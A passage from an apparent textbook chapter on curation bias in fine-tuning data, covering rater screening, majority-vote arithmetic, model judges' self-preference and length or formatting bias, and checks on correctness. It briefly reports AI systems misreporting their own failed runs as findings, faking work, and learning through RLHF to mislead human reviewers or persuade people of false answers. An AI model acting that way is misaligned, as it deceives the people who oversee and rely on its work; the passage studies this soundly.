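Stricter selection gives the curator's preferences more influence over the data, so it matters whose preferences they are. Developers who use human curators largely decide this when they recruit and screen raters, write guidelines and combine votes. If they use a model as the judge instead, they inherit whatever preferences it learned in training.

### Recruiting, instructing and screening raters

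*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT's labelers in unusual detail. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data company. The contractors wrote the SFT demonstrations for about 13,000 training prompts. They also ranked between four and nine model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained the reward model on those rankings. The rankings had some influence on SFT too, because OpenAI used the reward model's scores to choose which fine-tuned version to keep.

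Of the 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. OpenAI's previous project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), used contractors to compare summaries, and the 21 who answered its survey were more likely to be White and American. OpenAssistant, an open dataset from 2023, relied on thousands of volunteers who wrote messages and rated one another's. These volunteers were presumably keener on AI than most people.

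Guidelines can introduce curation bias even when raters follow them faithfully. During the InstructGPT project, OpenAI told raters who were labeling training data to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. It reversed the order for the final evaluations because it cared more about truthfulness and harmlessness. A helpful but slightly untruthful answer could therefore rank highly in the training data and poorly in the evaluation.

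Screening can narrow the range of opinion in a pool of labellers. OpenAI's researchers labelled a set of test items and looked for applicants who agreed with them, with a soft cut-off of 75% both for flagging sensitive content and for ranking outputs. Suppose a fifth of the items are contested, and two equally careful applicants each match the researchers on 85% of the rest. The applicant who shares the researchers' outlook also matches them on 85% of the contested items, but the other matches them on only 25%. Their total scores are 85% and 73%, so a strict 75% cut-off would reject the second applicant. The cut-off is also fairly high, given that OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time in the summarisation project.

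In one check on whether its choice of raters mattered, OpenAI hired more contractors from the same vendors without giving them the screening test, and used none of their work for training. These contractors preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of GPT-3, the original model, at about the same rate as the training raters did. They also agreed with each other slightly more often than the screened raters did (77.3% against 72.6%), so there is no sign that screening made the raters' judgments more uniform.

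This result is mildly reassuring, but the test was easy. GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions at all, so people who disagree about much else could still agree that InstructGPT was better. The new contractors also came from the same labour market as the old ones.

### What a majority vote removes

Developers often collect several verdicts on each candidate and go with the majority. If a share $p$ of the pool would accept a response, and a panel consists of $n$ raters drawn at random ($n$ odd), the panel accepts it with probability

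$$P_n(p)=\sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If 30% of raters would accept a response, a panel of three deciding by majority vote accepts it 21.6% of the time. The probability of exactly two acceptances is $3\times0.3^2\times0.7=0.189$, and the probability of three is $0.3^3=0.027$. A panel of nine accepts the same response only about 10% of the time.

| Raters who would accept | Panel of three accepts | Panel of nine accepts |
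|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21.6% | 9.9% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 26.7% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 90.1% |

Suppose a model gives two kinds of answer equally often, one that 70% of raters would accept and one that 30% would. The less popular kind makes up 30% of the accepted set if a single rater judges each answer, but only 10% if a panel of nine does. On a matter of taste, adding raters works like stricter selection, even if the developer thinks of it as quality control. Here it raises the implicit reward for giving the popular answer from 0.85 to 2.21.

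The same arithmetic is useful when an answer is either right or wrong. If each rater is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a panel of nine deciding by majority vote is right 90% of the time. The benefit depends on most raters being right. When only 30% of raters know the true answer and the rest share a misconception, a larger panel is more likely to reject the true answer.

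Majority voting also amplifies the effect of the rater pool's make-up. Suppose 80% of one group and 30% of another would accept a response. If the first group outnumbers the second four to one, 70% of raters would accept it. If the proportions are reversed, 40% would. With a randomly drawn panel of nine, the chance of a majority accepting the response is 90% in the first pool and 27% in the second, so the gap grows from 30 points to 63.

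### Whose writing a quality filter favours

Some people shape a dataset without seeing the candidates. An automatic quality filter learns from documents that people have already endorsed, as Gao's classifier learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to. Gururangan and colleagues, in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), rebuilt the filter OpenAI had used for GPT-3 and ran it on articles from high-school newspapers across the United States. The filter was more likely to give a high rating to articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas.

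All the articles were student journalism, so the filter was not just separating journalism from forum chatter. Its ratings also did not match other reasonable measures of quality, such as factual accuracy and literary acclaim. The study did not measure what a model trained on the filtered text would write. But if a developer uses such a filter to choose fine-tuning examples, the accepted set will probably over-represent the same writers, even though no rater expressed a view about them and no guideline covered them.

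### How much demographics explain

Several datasets record who gave each rating. POPQUORN contains offensiveness ratings of 1,500 Reddit comments by 262 people and politeness ratings of 3,718 emails by 506 people. For DICES-350, 104 raters judged whether 350 chatbot conversations were safe. PRISM, from 2024, links people's backgrounds to their preferences between chatbot responses.

Many studies of this kind find differences between groups of raters. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and notes that effects seem strongest when the text concerns the rater's own group, as when LGBTQ raters judge homophobic comments. The POPQUORN paper also found effects on more general text, but a 2022 study of annotators' gender found no relevant association.

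Average differences between groups of raters can be small. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) reanalysed the POPQUORN ratings in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored comments as 0.052 more offensive than the average rater did, which is about a fifth of one step on the original five-point scale. The averages for men and for women were both within 0.01 of the overall mean.

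Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether demographics help to predict an individual's ratings. They combined five datasets, including POPQUORN and DICES-350, into a set of 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people. They fine-tuned the language model Llama 3 8B to predict the rating that a particular person gave a particular text. Some versions of the model were given only the text. Others were also given the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number for the rater, or both.

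For raters who also appeared in the training data, demographics improved the predictions somewhat and the identification number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the number made no substantial difference. For new raters, demographics barely helped at all. The improvement for familiar raters came mostly from people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique, which suggests that the model had used the combination as a name tag. It had learned how certain people rate, and little about how groups do. (Not every study agrees. A 2023 paper by Eve Fleisig and colleagues found demographics more useful than identification numbers.)

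The two sets of findings are compatible. Suppose two groups of equal size have average ratings a fifth of a step apart, and ratings within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one step. Group membership then explains about 1% of the variation, so it is almost useless for predicting one person's rating. But if half of the more lenient group would accept a borderline response, only 42% of the other group would, and a panel of nine drawn entirely from that other group would accept it by majority vote about 31% of the time. Small differences between groups can therefore matter when many ratings are combined, but a developer who recruits one person from each group learns very little about any of the groups.

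All five tasks in the *Beyond Demographics* data are subjective, and all the raters were in the United States. The results provide little evidence about factual questions, where raters presumably differ more in knowledge and care than in outlook. The results also cover only labels, since none of these studies fine-tunes identical models on examples accepted by different pools and compares what the models write. The accepted distribution $q$ must reflect any difference in acceptance rates, but these studies don't show how much of it would survive in a trained model's behaviour.

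### Models as curators

Model judges are cheaper than people and can read every candidate, but they do not represent the average rater. Occhipinti and colleagues compared 23 open models' ratings of intimacy, offensiveness and politeness with those of different groups of people. When not told to adopt anyone's perspective, every model matched White raters more closely than Black or Asian raters once the three tasks were pooled, and matched university graduates more closely than people with only a high-school education. Asking one judge many times would average out its random errors but not this bias, and a panel of different models would not remove a bias they all share.

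Training changes whose judgements a model resembles. For 11 of these models, Occhipinti and colleagues compared the pretrained version with the version fine-tuned to follow instructions. The pretrained versions were generally closest to the oldest raters, and most of the instruction-tuned ones to the youngest. The gap between White and Black raters was smaller after instruction tuning. One might expect the change in age if developers had used young raters, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. But instruction tuning changes many things at once, so the comparison doesn't show that the raters caused the shift.

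Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, argue that adding more raters from a group will not be enough to align models with that group. They compared four small models with ten groups of raters from one dataset on offensive language. Young men from sub-Saharan Africa were the largest group, yet the models resembled them least when the researchers built each model's profile from three other datasets. However, the models had not been trained on these people's ratings, so the result can't show what training on those ratings would do. The figures were nearly identical for all four models. Lai and colleagues take that as a sign of a shared bias from pretraining, but it could also come from their method, which reduces each model to three numbers.

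Model judges may also favour their own writing. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how each of eight judges ranked its own medical answer with how outside judges ranked the same answer. All eight ranked their own answers more favourably than the outside judges did, and seven still did without the scoring rubric. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the names offers little protection. The judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family about as much as they favoured their own.

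Other studies find a less consistent pattern. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight of 20 judges favoured their own output, nine marked it down and three showed no measurable bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) suggests that some apparent self-preference is poor judgement. A judge that cannot solve a problem may pick its own wrong answer because it cannot tell which is right. The researchers used similarly capable models to estimate how often this would happen. After they corrected for this, the measured self-preference on a set of mathematics problems fell by about 99% on average, but seven of 11 judges still showed a significant preference for their own answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. A developer therefore has to measure the bias for each judge and task.

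The harm from self-preference depends on where the candidates come from. If one model wrote all of them, and the judge multiplies every candidate's chance of acceptance by the same factor, the factor cancels out of $q(y)=p(y)a(y)/Z$ and the mix of accepted responses to each prompt stays the same. If the judge instead lowers its standards for that model, worse candidates pass. Self-preference is more of a problem when the candidates come from mixed sources. Suppose humans wrote half the candidates, the judge's own model wrote the other half, and the two halves are equally good. If the judge accepts 50% of the human candidates and 60% of the model's, the human share of the data falls from 50% to about 45%.

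Candidate examples can differ in quality. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. If a judge favoured its own model's output on tasks like these, it could reject better human examples.

Even a judge with no such preference may struggle, because judging some work well takes the same skills as doing it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarises an earlier round of the same project, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too low a limit on response length. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer, and the model presented these failures as a key finding about the systems it was testing. A judge that makes the same mistake could well accept that report. The Center for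 AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the example of a faked 3D rendering, which a judge can detect only by opening the project file and inspecting the geometry. It also cites OpenAI's finding on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, that an automated grader agreed with human experts about five points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

Five points is not a large gap, and a model judge may be good enough for routine material. But a model repeats its errors across the whole dataset, while people's errors vary from rater to rater. Human raters also have consistent preferences, for instance in length and style, and they miss factual errors. Replacing people with a model makes the verdicts cheaper and more uniform, but usually gives the developer less information about where people disagree.

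### Remedies and their costs

A developer can recruit raters by stratum, setting a target number for each group, but this can require many more ratings. Occhipinti and colleagues used two genders, eight age bands, three racial groups and three levels of education, which makes 144 combinations, and had about six ratings per text. Getting one rating per text from every combination would take about 24 times as many. The law can also restrict this kind of recruitment. OpenAI said that it could not hire contractors on demographic criteria, and instead asked applicants which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

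Stratified recruitment achieves little if a majority vote follows. In the earlier example, 80% of one group and 30% of another would accept a response. Suppose every panel has two raters from the first group and one from the second. The two from the first group agree 68% of the time, and when they do, the third vote makes no difference. On matters of taste, a developer could instead use one randomly chosen rater's verdict, so a response that 30% of raters like has a 30% chance of acceptance. This costs nothing extra, but on factual questions it loses the accuracy that a vote can add.

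Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that asking a model judge to answer as a member of a particular group, though it would save money, is no substitute for recruiting people from that group. For instruction-tuned models, they found that this prompting had almost no effect on average and made the ratings worse for some groups. When they told the judges to rate offensiveness as a Black annotator would, the ratings rose by 0.080 and moved further from those of actual Black raters, who were only 0.052 above the average. Telling the judges to answer as a woman raised their ratings by 0.039, though real women's ratings were almost exactly average.

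A cheaper option is to record who accepted each example. If a developer keeps each rater's verdicts, it can later apply a different voting rule or remove one rater's influence without collecting new data. Orlikowski and colleagues found that models trained with raters' identification numbers were better at predicting how opinion would split on contested texts. These records help only with raters who have already judged a reasonable number of examples, and they carry a privacy risk. A rare combination of age, race, gender and education can identify a person without a name, and the model in that study could identify raters this way.

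For contested questions, a developer can keep a separate dataset of the answers each group accepts. If a tenth of the prompts are contested and there are three groups, collecting three sets of answers for those prompts adds about 20% to the labelling work. The datasets must also stay separate in training or carry labels that the model can see. Otherwise, SFT on the combined data teaches the model to give each group's answer some of the time, regardless of who is asking. Someone also has to decide which questions count as contested and which group's answers a given user should get, and those decisions are open to the same biases as the original choice of raters.

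## Keeping length and style from deciding acceptance

Human and model curators tend to favour longer answers, and often prefer lists, technical vocabulary and a confident tone. A curator can see these features at a glance, while checking a single claim may take minutes. Good answers also often have these features, since people who know a subject well usually have more to say about it and can give names and figures. A hurried curator who relies on them will be right much of the time.

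The preference for longer answers appears in ordinary human rankings. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) uses 3,200 pairs of OpenAssistant answers, each containing the answers that volunteers ranked first and second. The top answer was at least ten words longer in 1,894 pairs and at least ten words shorter in 1,083. The longer answer therefore ranked higher in 64% of the pairs whose lengths differed by at least ten words. We can't tell from these counts whether the volunteers liked length itself or what the extra words contained.

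### What a mild preference does to the data

Suppose a model writes two equally good answers to each prompt, one of 200 words and one of 300. The curator keeps the longer one 60% of the time and the shorter one otherwise. The candidates average 250 words, but the accepted examples average $0.6\times300+0.4\times200=260$. Training on them pulls the model towards longer answers with no gain in quality.

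Other choices can enlarge this ten-word increase. If nine raters with the same 60% preference vote on each pair, the longer answer wins 73% of the time and the accepted average rises to 273 words. Long answers also carry more weight in training because the SFT loss adds up over every word. Even with a single curator, the 300-word answers supply 69% of the words in the accepted set, compared with 60% of the words in the candidates. Repeating the cycle can add to the drift.

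The same 60% could also be entirely justified. If the longer answer were better in 60% of pairs, a perfect curator would produce an accepted set with the same lengths, so acceptance rates alone cannot show whether a curator is biased.

### Changing the feature while keeping the content

A developer can tell them apart by changing one feature of an answer, keeping its content the same, and seeing whether the verdict changes. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, state the condition formally. Let $T(z)$ be a prompt and response as they would have been if the response had length $z$. A reward model $r$ is free of length bias if

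$$r(T(z))=r(T(z'))$$

for all lengths $z$ and $z'$. They point out that such pairs are hard to make, since nobody can easily turn a 100-word response into the 50-word response that would otherwise have existed. Padding an answer is easier than shortening it without loss, so tests of length bias usually rely on padding.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) combined a padding test with a second test in which the longer answer was more complete. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long but with no new facts. In another 25, one answer was complete and the other was the same text cut to about 40% of its length. A judge that evaluates content should not prefer the padded answer, but should still prefer the complete answer to the cut one.

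All five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time, but they disagreed about padding. Soumik's bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer at −0.12. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer versions may behave differently.

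Formatting had a larger effect than length. When Soumik presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown (with headings, bullet points and bold text), four of the five judges strongly favoured markdown, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76, while the fifth, GPT-4o, scored +0.10. On a subset of 30 pairs, those four judges chose markdown between 73% and 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. The human figure is only a rough estimate of readers' preferences because it comes from two people and 30 pairs.

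Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used more human raters and more features. They asked a language model to rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, such as jargon, and then to rewrite the result to undo the exaggeration. They compared the two rewrites with each other, leaving out the original, so that any changes the rewriter habitually made would affect both sides. They collected human verdicts on 100 pairs for each of five features, taking the majority of three votes. The tested model's preference conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average. Reward models did worst on jargon and vagueness, disagreeing with people more than half the time.

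With lists, however, preference models chose the list version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. Differences in the questions and formatting may explain the apparent conflict with Soumik's 57%, as may the use of a majority vote, which makes a common preference look stronger. People can share the models' bias, so their agreement doesn't show that the preference is justified. Only the developer can decide whether its users need a list.

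Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of the problem to the reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 preference pairs, people chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had one. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. A model trained on those choices can turn a slight human preference into a strong one.

Specific detail and confidence sway judges too. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) describes a concreteness bias, in which judges give more credit to answers with citations, numbers and complex terms. It also reports that when a prompt asks for a summary but leaves out the text, judges tend to prefer an invented summary to an answer that asks for the missing text. In the vagueness result, by contrast, models preferred many broad claims to a few specific ones. Perhaps both kinds of answer look fuller. If so, a guideline that asks for specific detail would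 replace one cue with another.

### Training on the longest examples

A few experiments have accepted examples by length alone. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) kept the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on these and compared it with the same model fine-tuned on three other datasets: all of Alpaca; the 1,000 Alpaca examples that GPT-3.5-Turbo had scored highest for quality (the AlpaGasus method); and LIMA, 1,000 examples that researchers had picked from online forums or written themselves.

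GPT-4 compared the models' answers to 1,030 new instructions, with each pair presented in both orders. The model trained on the longest examples beat the LIMA model 46.3% of the time, lost 28.3%, and tied the rest. It also beat the other two models. The longest examples hardly overlapped with the highest-scoring ones, and GPT-3.5-Turbo had given most of the longest only 3.5 out of 5.

The gap was much smaller on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark where a model judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo.

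| Training data for Llama-2-7B | Win rate | Average response (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 2.74% | 586 |
| 1,000 highest-scoring | 2.69% | 745 |
| LIMA | 2.74% | 1,360 |
| 1,000 longest | 3.16% | 1,810 |
| 1,000 longest, rewritten | 6.00% | 1,732 |

Training on the longest examples beat training on LIMA by three or four prompts out of 805. But with the larger Llama-2-13B, training on LIMA did better (5.64% against 4.80%) at almost the same response length, and training on the highest-scoring examples did about as well as training on the longest, with responses half as long.

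For the last row of the table, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo criticise each of the 1,000 responses and write a better one. They suggested that it might adjust the level of detail or add bullet points. Training on the rewritten responses nearly doubled the win rate, while the model's answers became slightly shorter. The gain therefore came from something other than length, but the experiment can't separate better content from a style that the judge liked.

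Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, ran a similar comparison on three datasets. Shen's winning score is 1 plus the difference between wins and losses divided by the number of comparisons, so a tie scores 1. A model trained on the 1,000 longest Alpaca examples scored 1.45 against one trained on the full dataset, 1.41 against one trained on 1,000 examples chosen by ChatGPT's quality ratings, and 1.53 against one trained on 1,000 chosen for diversity. Training on the 1,000 shortest examples gave a score of only 0.15 against the full dataset. The effect was weaker on the other two datasets. On WizardLM, which has 70,000 more complex instructions, the 1,000 longest examples did worse than the full set, and Shen had to keep 4,200 to reach 1.19.

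Selecting examples by length also changed which prompts were included. In the longest Alpaca examples, about 70% of the instructions asked the model to write, generate, create or compose something. Part of the benefit may have come from training on longer writing tasks rather than from longer answers to the same questions.

### When the test shares the bias

GPT-4 judged most of these comparisons, and if it prefers long answers, it will favour a model that learned to write them. Both papers tried to rule this out. When Shen told GPT-4 to ignore length, it gave the same verdict as before 94% of the time. This is weak evidence, because a judge that still favoured length despite the instruction would also give the same verdicts. Shen also read 50 of the wins and found only four where GPT-4 had preferred a worse answer because it was more detailed. In 33 others, the two answers met the request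 about equally well, and Shen agreed with GPT-4 that the detail made the winner more helpful.

Zhao and colleagues made the competing models write more. One test prevented those models from ending an answer before the 150th token, which equalised lengths but forced them to continue when they might have finished. A better test, with a different base model, changed lengths through the prompt. The model trained on all of Alpaca then averaged 197 tokens per answer, against 184 for the model trained on the longest examples. GPT-4 and PaLM-2 still judged the latter's answers better. Human raters told to disregard length also preferred the longest-examples model to the full-Alpaca model, in 71% of 425 verdicts. Nobody ran the human comparison against models trained on LIMA or the highest-scoring examples.

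Multiple-choice and short-answer tests avoid the problem because they give no extra credit for length. On these tests, Zhao and colleagues found that models trained on the longest examples scored about the same as models trained on the highest-scoring ones. Both were roughly a point above the original model, while the model trained on LIMA was nearly three points above it. Shen found that training on the longest examples gave an average of 49.9, compared with 48.1 for quality selection and 46.2 for the full dataset.

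Zhao and colleagues call their checks conclusive evidence that the judges' length bias does not explain the results. That seems too strong for the comparisons without human judges, but the bias probably doesn't explain everything. Alpaca's responses are mostly short, and selecting the longest ones may have fixed a real shortcoming. A developer whose candidates are already long has less reason to expect a gain from doing the same. LIMA's examples were more than twice as long as the longest from Alpaca, and the model trained on them still lost the head-to-head comparison.

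### Comparing answers of similar length

The simplest correction is to make the curator choose between answers of about the same length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) does this for benchmarks by giving the judge a reference answer from the same length range as the answer under test. A curator can do the same by sorting each prompt's candidates into length ranges and picking a winner within each. The lengths need not match exactly, since Park and colleagues found that length began to mislead their judge once the bad answer was more than twice as long as the good one. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) uses that ratio as a limit when testing for other biases.

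Matching also removes some differences that the developer may want to reward. Hu and colleagues divide an answer's appeal into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency, and the amount of information it contains. In their tests, detailed answers from GPT-4 beat its ordinary ones, which beat its concise ones, but pasting the same answer three times lowered its win rate. The judge seems to have been rewarding information, which longer answers usually contain more of. A curator who compares only answers of equal length gives an answer less credit for covering something that a shorter one omits, and no credit for making the same point in half the words.

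A judge can then rely instead on how informative an answer looks. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) studied models that judge answers to questions about images. One question was about the name of a park, which the image did not show. The judge preferred an answer that invented a name, although the same model, when asked directly, answered that the name couldn't be determined.

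Zou and colleagues measured this bias as a difference in accuracy. GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3% of the time when they preferred the more informative answer and 26.3% when they preferred the less informative one, a gap of 59.0 points. Equalising the lengths reduced the gap to 44.6 points, so about three quarters of it remained. For three other judges, between 61% and 83% of the gap remained. The figures may be lower for questions without images, where a judge has only text to check.

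### Quotas within length bands

A developer can also accept the same share of candidates from every length band. In the example with 200-word and 300-word answers, accepting half of each brings the average back to 250 words.

Length quotas lower precision when quality differs with length. Suppose there are 100 short candidates, 30 of them good, and 100 long ones, 60 of them good. Without quotas, a perfect curator would accept the 90 good examples and nothing else. With a quota of 45 from each length band, the same curator must accept 15 bad short answers and reject 15 good long ones, so precision falls from 100% to 83%. Setting separate quotas for each type of prompt helps, because a recipe and a one-line translation need different lengths.

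Wang and colleagues apply the same idea to reward models. They sort responses into length bins and penalise the model during training if its scores are distributed differently across bins. A model can meet this condition and still have the length bias they want to remove. If length and quality were unrelated, an unbiased model would meet it, but so would one that overrates some long answers and underrates others by the same amount. Wang and colleagues also test a version that equalises the scores separately among preferred and rejected responses, which should leave more room for a real link between length and quality.

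Quotas don't remove length preferences within a band. If a band runs from 200 to 300 words, the curator can still favour answers near the top. Narrower bands reduce this, but the curator may then fill each quota based on formatting or density of detail.

### Subtracting the effect of length

Regression adjustment compares all the candidates in a single pool. The developer fits a statistical model that predicts the curator's verdict from length and other features, then recalculates the verdict with the length term removed. AlpacaEval 2 corrects its win rates this way. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* notes it is not yet clear whether models can still game the corrected score.

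The method cannot tell a bias towards length from a real benefit of length. Let $V$ be an answer's true quality, $L$ its length in hundreds of words and $S$ the curator's score. Suppose that

$$S=V+0.2L,\qquad V=0.3L+e,$$

where $e$ is the part of quality unrelated to length. A regression of $S$ on $L$ finds a slope of 0.5, and subtracting $0.5L$ leaves only $e$. The correction has removed the 0.2 that came from bias and also the 0.3 that came from real quality. A developer can avoid this by estimating the bias from padded pairs, where the content is the same, and subtracting only that. Even then, a straight line may fit poorly, since an extra 100 words means more to a 50-word answer than to a 1,000-word one.

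Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, built a length penalty into the scorers they used to choose preference pairs. They also gave these scorers a more balanced mix of pairs won by the longer answer and pairs won by the shorter one. Without the two corrections, length skewed the scores and the selected data trained a worse model. Setting the penalty too high also hurt results. Because the penalty covers only length, jargon or a list can still raise a score without making the answer longer.

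### Rewriting before judging

Soumik recommends removing formatting differences before judging, or telling the judge to ignore them. Asking judges to reason step by step also reduced the preference for markdown, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A script can strip out markdown, while having a model rewrite every candidate in a common style can also even out length and tone.

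Rewriting candidates into a shared style can remove useful features. A table may be the best way to compare five products, and "probably" may accurately report uncertainty. A rewriter can also correct or introduce errors, in which case the curator is judging the rewriter's work. Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting, which guards against a rewriter's consistent habits but not its occasional mistakes. Once the candidates share a style, the number of specific claims probably becomes the easiest difference to see.

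The developer must then decide whether to train on the original or the rewritten version of each accepted answer. Training on the originals keeps the candidates' mix of styles, while training on the rewrites gives every example the rewriter's style, including any habits that nobody checked. Zhao and colleagues got a doubled win rate from rewritten examples, so this choice can have a large effect.

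Zou and colleagues use rewriting to deal with invented detail. Giving the judge a reference answer made it harder to mislead, but also led it to reject correct details that the reference omitted. Instead, they have the judge correct both candidates against the image, merge them into one text and compare each original with that text. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.8%, though a 44.8-point gap in favour of informative answers remained.

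### Changing the judge or the prompt

Developers can also train the judge not to rely on these features. Bharadwaj and colleagues took preference pairs where neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected answer, and fine-tuned reward models on the result. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest improvements on vagueness and jargon. The correction went too far for lists and flattery, because the models had not been favouring those features more than people did. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% over lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% over flattery.

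*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* questions whether there is a single right length to aim for. A request for information about a tennis player might call for a few sentences on a phone or several pages in a report. The paper therefore adds word limits to the prompts in its preference data, and an answer that breaks the limit loses even if people originally preferred it. In an accepted-example dataset, a developer could state a word limit in each prompt that the accepted response respects. The model would then learn to connect length with the request, and the curator could reject overlong answers without guessing what the user wanted. The developer would still have to choose a default length for users who don't specify one, and the limits would not affect a curator's taste for lists or confident claims.

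## Checking that accepted answers are correct, not just plausible

A curator who ignores length and style can still accept a wrong answer. Developers use several checks to prevent this, each covering something different. The weakest is a person's or model's impression that an answer reads well. Graders can use a rubric, which is a list of written criteria, to check whether an answer contains particular things, or an answer key to check the final result of a calculation. Tests check what a program does when it runs. Expert review can in principle cover everything, including the reasoning, but it costs the most. Wrong answers can pass any of these checks, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong depends on the candidates as well as the check.

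### The share of accepted answers that are wrong

Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of the candidates is correct, that every correct candidate passes, and that each wrong one passes with probability $\epsilon$. Correct candidates that pass then make up $\alpha$ of the pool, and wrong ones that pass make up $(1-\alpha)\epsilon$. The share of accepted candidates that are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}.$$

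Precision is one minus this share. If $\epsilon$ is 5% and half the candidates are correct, 4.8% of the accepted ones are wrong. If only 5% of the candidates are correct, the same check leaves 49% of the accepted ones wrong. Out of 1,000 candidates, all 50 correct ones pass, but so do about 48 of the 950 wrong ones. To bring the share down to 5%, the check would have to accept only about one in 360 wrong candidates. Knowing that a check catches 95% of wrong answers is therefore not enough to predict how clean the dataset will be.

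Real checks also reject some correct candidates. If the check's recall is $r$, the first term in the denominator becomes $r\alpha$. In the second example, a recall of 50% raises the share of accepted answers that are wrong from 49% to 66%.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, derive the formula from Bayes' theorem and then consider the effect of drawing more candidates per problem. The number of draws does not appear in the formula, but it affects which problems enter the dataset. A problem that the model passes once in 16 tries will usually contribute no accepted answers from two draws, but will often contribute at least one from 16.

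When a problem's candidates pass only once in $N$ tries, Rao and colleagues estimate $\alpha$ by setting the expected pass rate, $\alpha+(1-\alpha)\epsilon$, equal to $1/N$. With $\epsilon$ at 5%, the chance that the passing answer is wrong is 5% for $N=2$, 37% for $N=8$ and 79% for $N=16$. These figures are rough, because one pass in $N$ tries is weak evidence about $\alpha$, and $\epsilon$ surely varies between problems. But Rao and colleagues prove that the risk of a wrong answer still rises with $N$ when $\alpha$ is treated as uncertain.

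### Answers that read well

People tend to miss errors in confident text. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark specific errors in model responses and another group score the same responses for overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

They then prompted models to write either assertively or cautiously, and compared the crowdworkers' error marks with their own careful annotations. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive responses, even though they were instructed to look facts up. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, partly because the cautious responses were shorter, but the crowdworkers marked more. A curator with this bias does more harm than the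 one in the earlier example, who preferred confident answers that were as accurate as the cautious ones.

The study also found that when people checked for specific errors before giving an overall score, their scores reflected the errors more closely. Developers can therefore improve reviews with little extra effort by asking reviewers to list errors before deciding whether to accept an answer.

A reviewer's error rate also depends on which model wrote the candidates. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. After RLHF, the model was no better at the tasks, but people's false-positive rate had risen by 24.1% on a question-answering task and by 18.3% on a programming task. This increase in $\epsilon$ matters for recipes, such as DeepSeek R1's, that take candidates from a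 model already trained with RL.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people answered factual questions and then discussed some of them with an AI assistant for about a minute. The assistants could persuade people of false answers, and the researchers found no evidence that true answers were easier to argue for. Assistants that had been helpful earlier were more persuasive than unhelpful ones. The groups were small, and talking to an assistant is different from reviewing its work, but a reviewer who has just read twenty good answers may well be less careful with the next one.

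Reviewers' attitudes to AI also seem to affect how accurately they check answers. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked tables that an AI system had already filled in, and were correct about two thirds of the time. Those who viewed AI less favourably changed more entries, including some that were already right, but were more accurate overall. A developer who recruits AI enthusiasts, as OpenAssistant probably did, may therefore accept more wrong answers.

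### Answers that meet a rubric

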